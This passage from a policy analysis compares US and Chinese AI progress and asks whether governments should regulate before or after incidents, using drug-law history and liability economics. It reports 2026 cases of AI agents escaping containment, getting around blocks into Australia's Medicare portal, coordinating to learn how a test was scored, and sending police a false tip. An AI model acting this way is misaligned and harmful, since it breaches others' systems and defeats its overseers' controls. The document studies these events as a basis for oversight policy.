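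That test favours open models. The researchers treated an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When they required its actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The estimate is a fair guide to China's position at the time, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

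UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, looked only at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that two Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks, although the institute had fewer simulated attacks and treats them as weaker evidence.

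UK AISI cautions that this result does not measure other abilities or predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Later tests suggest that they had not matched it by the autumn. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American government tests but was still far behind the leading American models.

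*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a very different estimate the same month. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put top Chinese models only 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure comes from comparing DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months, and scores tend to bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models.

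Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the private testers often ran open models through outside hosting companies, which may have made the models perform worse.

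The most recent estimate is the largest and the least supported. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests a gap of up to nine months but gives no method. All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lead could be larger or smaller if those were counted. Four to seven months seems a reasonable range for 2026, though the lead in hacking is more likely to be above that range than below it.

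Price matters in a race as well as capability. One long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A Chinese model that is half a year behind in capability may still win customers who care more about price.

Qian argues that Americans often mistake other Chinese strengths for a lead at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Fears of a brain drain look exaggerated too. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

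### What a 30-day review would cost

Even if the 30-day window in the June executive order were compulsory and delayed every release by its full length, American models would still reach the market first, because the delay would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one.

Repeated 30-day reviews would add up if the company waited for each one to end before starting its next model. At two major models a year, the delays would eliminate a four-month lead over Chinese developers in two years, assuming those developers kept up their pace. If the company instead started training its next model on schedule, every model would come out 30 days late, but its lead wouldn't shrink any further with each release.

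A delay in deployment need not delay development. Companies have strong reasons to keep working while a model is under review. Reviewers need a copy of the finished model but not the research staff or most of the chips, and the developer can usually keep using the model internally.

Delaying a release could still slow development somewhat. The company would earn less money to spend on chips, and it would learn later how customers use the model. Under the August framework, a developer's staff reportedly have only limited use of a model while officials examine it. That could slow research directly, especially at a company whose models help to build their successors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before such use is meant to slow development. If these delays did not accumulate from one model to the next, the wait would use up half to three quarters of a four-month lead.

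A later release also delays anyone who copies a model by studying its answers. A Chinese developer can't send questions to an American model until it is released, so a 30-day review before release postpones the start of the copying.

Businesses that want to use the model do lose 30 days of its benefits, and a country that gets its advantage from using AI widely loses a little of that advantage. But companies usually take much longer than a month to change how they work, so this loss is probably small unless reviews regularly overrun.

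### Buying time with chip controls

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they can slow down without falling behind. The main tool for this is export controls on chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and these restrictions affect AI development more directly than any rule on releasing models.

But American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

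If all 880,000 chips were about as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals still show how quickly one government decision could outweigh a 30-day review. In the short term, the sales would help Chinese developers catch up, though a supporter might say they would also keep those developers dependent on American suppliers.

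Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As American controls tightened, countries such as Malaysia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 restricts data-centre rentals to Chinese companies above a fairly small threshold. Data centres that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. Officials now maintain that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which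 surprised much of the industry.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training a frontier model, which needs many chips working closely together, but they could be enough to run a finished one. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, so officials will have to check that customers don't use the capacity for anything else.

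Early signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. These are second-hand reports from the first weeks of the rule, and companies postpone releases for many reasons.

The longer-term effect of export controls is hard to judge. The gap in cyber capabilities narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 despite the controls, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst credits Chinese researchers with getting more out of domestic hardware. But Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad for much of that time, so the period doesn't show how well controls would work without that loophole. Nor does anyone know how large the gap would have been if China had been able to buy chips freely.

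Some members of Congress are trying to add several chip bills to the annual defence act so that the restrictions are harder for a president to relax. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exported chips to have a location verification feature. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader have supported adding chip restrictions to the defence act, Lau and colleagues report, but Congress had not agreed on a final text by the start of December.

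Chip controls could give American legislators more room for safety rules, since a country with a longer lead can accept a longer delay and still stay ahead. They could also make the cooperative outcome in the second game harder to reach, because Chinese leaders may conclude that Washington wants to win the race rather than make it safer. And a longer lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra time to reduce risk. A government that extends its lead by three months but requires no additional testing makes its country stronger without making it safer from its own models.

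### Stolen and copied models

Even without any delay, a company could lose its lead on a model if someone stole the weights. The thief would get a finished model without paying to train it, but would still need chips to run it and would not automatically learn how to build the next one.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. He offers no evidence, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The possibility still matters to the race argument, because a country that released its models immediately but guarded them badly could lose far more of its lead than one that took 30 days to test each model and kept its weights secure.

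Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a rule might slow American developers for a time but still protect the country's lead. The November rule, however, formally abolished a US licence requirement for exporting the weights of some models, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that was never enforced. The requirement covered lawful transfers and would not have stopped theft, but its repeal leaves chips as the main target of American export rules.

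Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Many people in the industry believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, although several leading Chinese developers deny it. Distillation requires access to the model, so immediate worldwide release makes it easier. Identity checks, limits on unusually heavy use and an initial period when only selected partners have access make it harder, and some of these are also common safety measures.

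In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. If such measures work, they could lengthen the lead by more than a short review would reduce it. They are unlikely to work perfectly, because a determined customer can spread its questions over many accounts.

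### How much China restrains its own developers

AI services offered to the public in China mostly have to go through the filing system before launch, and since September 2025 their providers have also had to label AI-generated content. For these services, the race argument is based on a false premise, that Chinese companies can release whatever they like while American ones wait.

Chinese developers narrowed the gap in hacking while these rules applied to them, which counts against the claim that a country must fall behind if it requires companies to get approval before they launch. However, they might have moved faster without the rules, and copying and rented chips may have helped them.

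The comparison is less reassuring about the dangers that worry American officials. The filing system mostly covers content and leaves out internal use, so a Chinese laboratory can train its next model as fast as its chips and money allow. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Whatever checks the model went through in China evidently did not prevent its developer from releasing it with those safeguards.

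China's government thus restrains its developers where it sees a threat to its own control, and does much less about some risks to other countries. An American official guessing whether China would "regulate" in the second game could not infer the answer from the filing system alone, because it covers different dangers. A Chinese official would have a similar problem with American companies' voluntary promises.

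## Whether governments can wait for incidents before they act

A government that fears falling behind its rivals can also let developers carry on, watch for damage, and write rules once it knows which dangers are real. Most governments took roughly this approach to AI agents in 2026, and that year's incidents give a fair idea of how soon officials learn of problems and how they respond.

### The incidents of 2026

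In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

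OpenAI then searched its records of earlier training and tests, and found that one of its models had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. These happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026) reports that Meta and Google models also escaped containment and tried to compromise private systems, but gives no dates.

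| Case | Event | When the company knew | When others found out | What governments then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part later that month | A US Senate inquiry, American subpoenas and questions from the European Commission |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | Australian government: 10 September. Public: 24 September | A rapid review, 18 recommendations and a promised law |
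| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | American subpoenas and questions from the European Commission |
| Meta and Google models | Undated | Not reported | By 24 September | No known action on these cases alone |

Officials learned of the three dated cases only because the victim or the developer disclosed them, so they can't know how many similar events they have missed. More cases followed in the autumn. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported in October that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites, and that one had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

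### The 84 days before Australia heard

The Medicare case is the best documented, because in November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), it was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. It also wrote files to the server, but no one has found evidence that it saw medical records.

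OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the company emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI gave notice of the intrusion 83 days after it happened, with both dates in Australian time. Subtracting the American date of the intrusion from the Australian date of the notice gives 84. OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before giving notice. The company attributed those 29 days of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

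The table applies the two main deadlines in American state law to these dates, as if those laws had covered the case.

| Deadline | When the clock starts | Latest date for notice | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of the intrusion | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days | 12 August | 27 August | 14 |
| 15 days | 10 September, if a company "discovers" an incident only when it has finished checking | 25 September | 0 |
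| 72 hours | 19 June, the event itself | 22 June | 80 |

The last row is unrealistic, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days of silence, but only better monitoring by OpenAI, or by the Australian agency that ran the portal, would have shortened the 54 days before that.

The state laws would probably not have helped, because they mostly define a critical safety incident as one that causes serious harm. They also count a model deceiving its developer, but nothing published suggests that this model deceived OpenAI. Even if the event had qualified, the company would have had to report it to a US state office. A reporting deadline helps only if the law also covers the right events and sends the report to someone who can use it.

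Reporting quickly does make reports less accurate, though by less than OpenAI's explanation implies. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in a statement at the end of the month, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Four weeks of checking had not prevented the mistake. Companies should probably report early and correct themselves later, as New York's law allows.

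### What happened afterwards

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The inquiry does not appear to have produced a report. Hawley's party loses its Senate majority in January, so Democrats will decide whether to continue it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing material, which suggests it may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*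 (2026), so it is not purely a response to the break-ins. The FTC had announced no charges by early December.

Congress has passed no law in response. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed a caucus to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress. Democrats have also signalled that they plan to hold hearings on how companies disclose such incidents.

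Australia went further than any other country. In its *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked a rapid review to consider when AI companies should have to notify the government and whether existing offences and penalties deter them. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told departments at the end of September to check the security of their outdated systems.

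A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting scheme, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee then recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report incidents. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early as a condition of training them in Australia.

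On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He also promised a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported.

The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the Australian government to "consider" mandatory reporting. Some news reports made this sound more settled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, for example, said that Australia "will make it mandatory" to report rogue models immediately. Ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027. In early December, nearly six months after the intrusion, Australia had imposed no new reporting duty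 on AI developers, and no other country appears to have enacted one because of the summer's incidents.

OpenAI has also faced no penalty. In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but by November nobody expected any. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence it cites doesn't establish this. The federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody, including the government that was the victim, had formally reported a crime.

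### Acting on a warning instead of on harm

In 2026, governments also reacted to what a model could do, before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of the month the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) had published guidance on it. The Centre advised that well-run conventional defences still slowed the model down. It also noted that, in a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that it found using the model.

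In June, the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in their *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (ASD, 2026) that assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date within months. The American executive order of 2 June was also a response to Mythos Preview.

These reactions came within weeks, at least as quickly as the reactions to harm, and focused on helping defenders. After the break-ins, officials mostly investigated the developers and planned reporting duties. Officials can act on a warning only if someone gives one, and Anthropic did so voluntarily.

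A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. The Australian guidance appeared seven weeks before the agent got into the Medicare portal, an old system, so the government had the advice in time but had not secured the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site only after the intrusion.

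### Evidence first, with liability in the meantime

This record gives some support to waiting. Legislators who wrote AI laws before 2026 mostly imagined a company selling a dangerous product. The summer's break-ins happened during training and tests, a stage that the EU's AI Act largely does not regulate. A government that had waited would know to cover that stage. The break-ins also did fairly little harm, and Albanese himself called the direct consequences of the Medicare intrusion minor.

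On this view, companies don't need a regulator to make them careful while governments learn, because they can expect to pay for any harm they cause. Whether that expectation is enough is an old question in the economics of law. Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor and economist, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). His analysis implies that liability works best under four conditions:

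- companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them;
- companies can pay for all the harm they might cause;
- victims are likely to sue and win;
- lawsuits cost society less than running a system of regulation.

AI developers mostly meet the condition about knowledge. OpenAI had records of what its model did, while the Australian government had noticed nothing. OpenAI itself didn't know what had happened for 54 days, which weakens the point a little. But liability could give a company a reason to monitor its agents better, provided it expected to pay for harm it had failed to notice. Governments know more than developers about some risks, such as which power stations still run vulnerable software.

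A large AI company could easily compensate an agency for a damaged website, but no AI developer could compensate the world for a pandemic. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion in lost output by 2024. By contrast, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", as Bot Mutiny reports. That is a good objection to fixed fines but not to full liability, which grows with the harm.

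The condition about lawsuits looks weakest, because to sue, a victim has to notice the intrusion, find out whose model did it and prove a loss. Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, had not noticed the intrusion when OpenAI's email arrived. It would also have had trouble showing much damage, because the model took no personal records. If someone used a published model to attack a hospital, the victims might never learn which model it was.

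It is unclear whether relying on courts after incidents would cost less than funding a regulator. A regulator has to pay staff every year, including years when nothing goes wrong and courts would cost little. But it would have only a few frontier developers to supervise, and a trial about why a model behaved as it did would need expensive experts on both sides.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two weaker conditions combine. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would reduce the expected harm by $90 million, so society should want the company to buy it. But if the company could pay only $30 billion before going bankrupt, and victims would trace the disaster to the company half the time, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $13.5 million. The company would save money by doing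 without it.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes letting courts add punitive damages when a model causes modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. A company would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe bankrupted it. The proposal depends on someone being able to win a case over the smaller harm, and the Medicare intrusion may not have been such a case.

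Under the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, rather than whether anyone at the company intended the harm. Prosecutors would still have to learn of the harm first.

Liability therefore suits harm that is limited, visible and easy to trace. Shavell concluded that governments often do best by using liability and regulation together.

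### When waiting costs too much

The value of waiting depends mostly on how bad the first serious incident is likely to be. Suppose a rule would cost companies and the government $200 million a year and would halve a 10 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident. Adopting it now makes sense if the incident would do more than $4 billion of damage. A government that expects more break-ins like the one in Canberra should probably wait and learn, but one that thinks the first serious incident might be an engineered disease should act now, even if the rule is clumsy. People who disagree about waiting often disagree about which of these is more likely, and the incidents of 2026 can't settle that because mild accidents are weak evidence about rare disasters.

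A government can also learn from incidents only if it hears about them. OpenAI might never have found the Medicare intrusion if the attack on Hugging Face had not led it to search billions of training and test runs. So even a government that plans to wait and learn from incidents needs at least one law beforehand, requiring companies to report them.

The third problem with waiting is that legislators may write poor laws in a crisis. WilmerHale expects that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and give lawmakers room for more sweeping measures. Those measures might be good, but members of Congress would have little time to assess them.

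The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company accounts, is a much-discussed example. President George W. Bush signed it in July 2002, about five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had paid little attention to the best studies, which gave little support to several of the law's main requirements. The law's defenders value the independent body it created to oversee auditors. Both sides can accept that Congress had little chance to separate the useful parts from the rest.

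### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law shows that disasters can lead to regulation, but only after people have died. In 1937 the Tennessee company S. E. Massengill sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law had required the company to test the mixture for safety. Officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000.

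Congress had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the government evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If officials did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

That rule protected most Americans from the next disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence, and the company could not start selling the drug while she did. Doctors in Europe and Australia then linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but there were only 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors as a trial.

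The near miss led to another law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over prices, and his bill had stalled. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a version of the bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and get the agency's explicit approval, instead of waiting for a deadline to pass.

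The thalidomide scandal gave Kefauver the votes in 1962 for a reform he wanted for other reasons, a requirement to prove that drugs worked. The requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but a dangerous one, and the 1938 law already covered safety. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, with little benefit to patients. Others replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the drugs that never reached the market were probably useless.

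Both laws came after real harm, and the United States ended up with a drug system many countries copied, which supporters of waiting can cite in their favor. But more than 100 people died before the first law passed, and American children were fortunate that it was already in place when thalidomide arrived around 1960. Britain had no comparable approval law, and hundreds of British children were born with defects. Even then, the country relied on a voluntary scheme until Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968.

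The comparison also understates one risk of waiting. In 1937, inspectors tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons of elixir that Massengill had made, but nobody could recover the copies of an AI model whose weights were already on thousands of private disks.

### Why some disasters lead to laws and others don't

Political scientists call an event like the 1937 poisonings a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines it roughly as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms, or could harm, a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time.

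Birkland found that disasters alone do not reliably change policy, and that much depends on whether organised groups already have proposals and push for them. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after more than a decade of deadlock. Fewer organised experts and campaigners worked on hurricanes, which led to money for rebuilding more often than to policies to reduce the damage from the next storm.

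The AI incidents of 2026 fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. The Australian public heard about the Medicare intrusion 97 days after it happened. The harm had no identifiable victims, and ministers reassured people from the first day. This may help explain why the incidents have led to many inquiries and no statutes.

Organised groups and legislators, however, have drafts ready in Washington, Canberra and Brussels, so a deadly incident would probably lead to a law quickly. If the drug laws are a guide, that law would consist largely of those drafts, whether or not they fitted the incident. Legislators who want to wait therefore still have a good reason to write careful bills now.

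### Rules prepared in advance

Legislators could pass a rule before a disaster but delay its effect until a defined event occurs. Companies would avoid the cost of complying if the event never occurred, and legislators would not have to draft the rule in a panic.

Financial regulators already use triggers set in advance, which remove some of the temptation to delay. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. A 1991 law also requires American bank regulators to intervene as a bank's capital drops through fixed thresholds. Congress passed it because officials had let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, which made the eventual losses larger.

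For AI, a set of triggers might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Defined event | What it starts |
|---|---|
| A developer has good reason to believe that its agent entered an outside system without permission | The developer tells the system's owner and government within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt |
| It confirms one such intrusion | It searches its earlier training and test records within 30 days |
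| It finds a second within a year | An outside evaluator must approve its test environment before it reconnects similar agents to the internet |
| A model passes a set level in tests of help with biological weapons | Stricter rules on security and access apply before anyone outside the testing team uses it |

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to start its search on 20 July, when it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and tell Australia by 15 August. The Medicare case would have counted as a second intrusion, so the company would have needed outside approval for its test environment from mid-August. Hawley and other politicians were still opening inquiries in September.

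The last row differs from the others because its trigger is a capability, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. A trigger that requires deaths comes too late for irreversible dangers. Most triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act are of this kind, and the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have met them.

Triggers can fail if legislators choose the wrong measure. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its official capital ratios were still comfortably above the thresholds in the 1991 law because they ignored most of the losses on its bonds. A test score could mislead in the same way, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested. Regulators would need some power to act when no trigger had fired, and legislators would have to review regularly how the triggers are defined.

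A company could also avoid a trigger by not looking for incidents. Rules that punish every reported intrusion would give companies more reason not to look. The Australian review suggested protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The protection would resemble the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that a company shares about a cyberattack. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually escape a penalty, and the authorities learn about dangers they would otherwise miss.

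According to HeadTopics, Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time but has not yet settled how long they will have. Companies that report late shouldn't get this protection, or the deadline would mean little. The Medicare case suggests that Australian legislators should decide when the reporting period starts and which near misses count at least as carefully as they decide its length.
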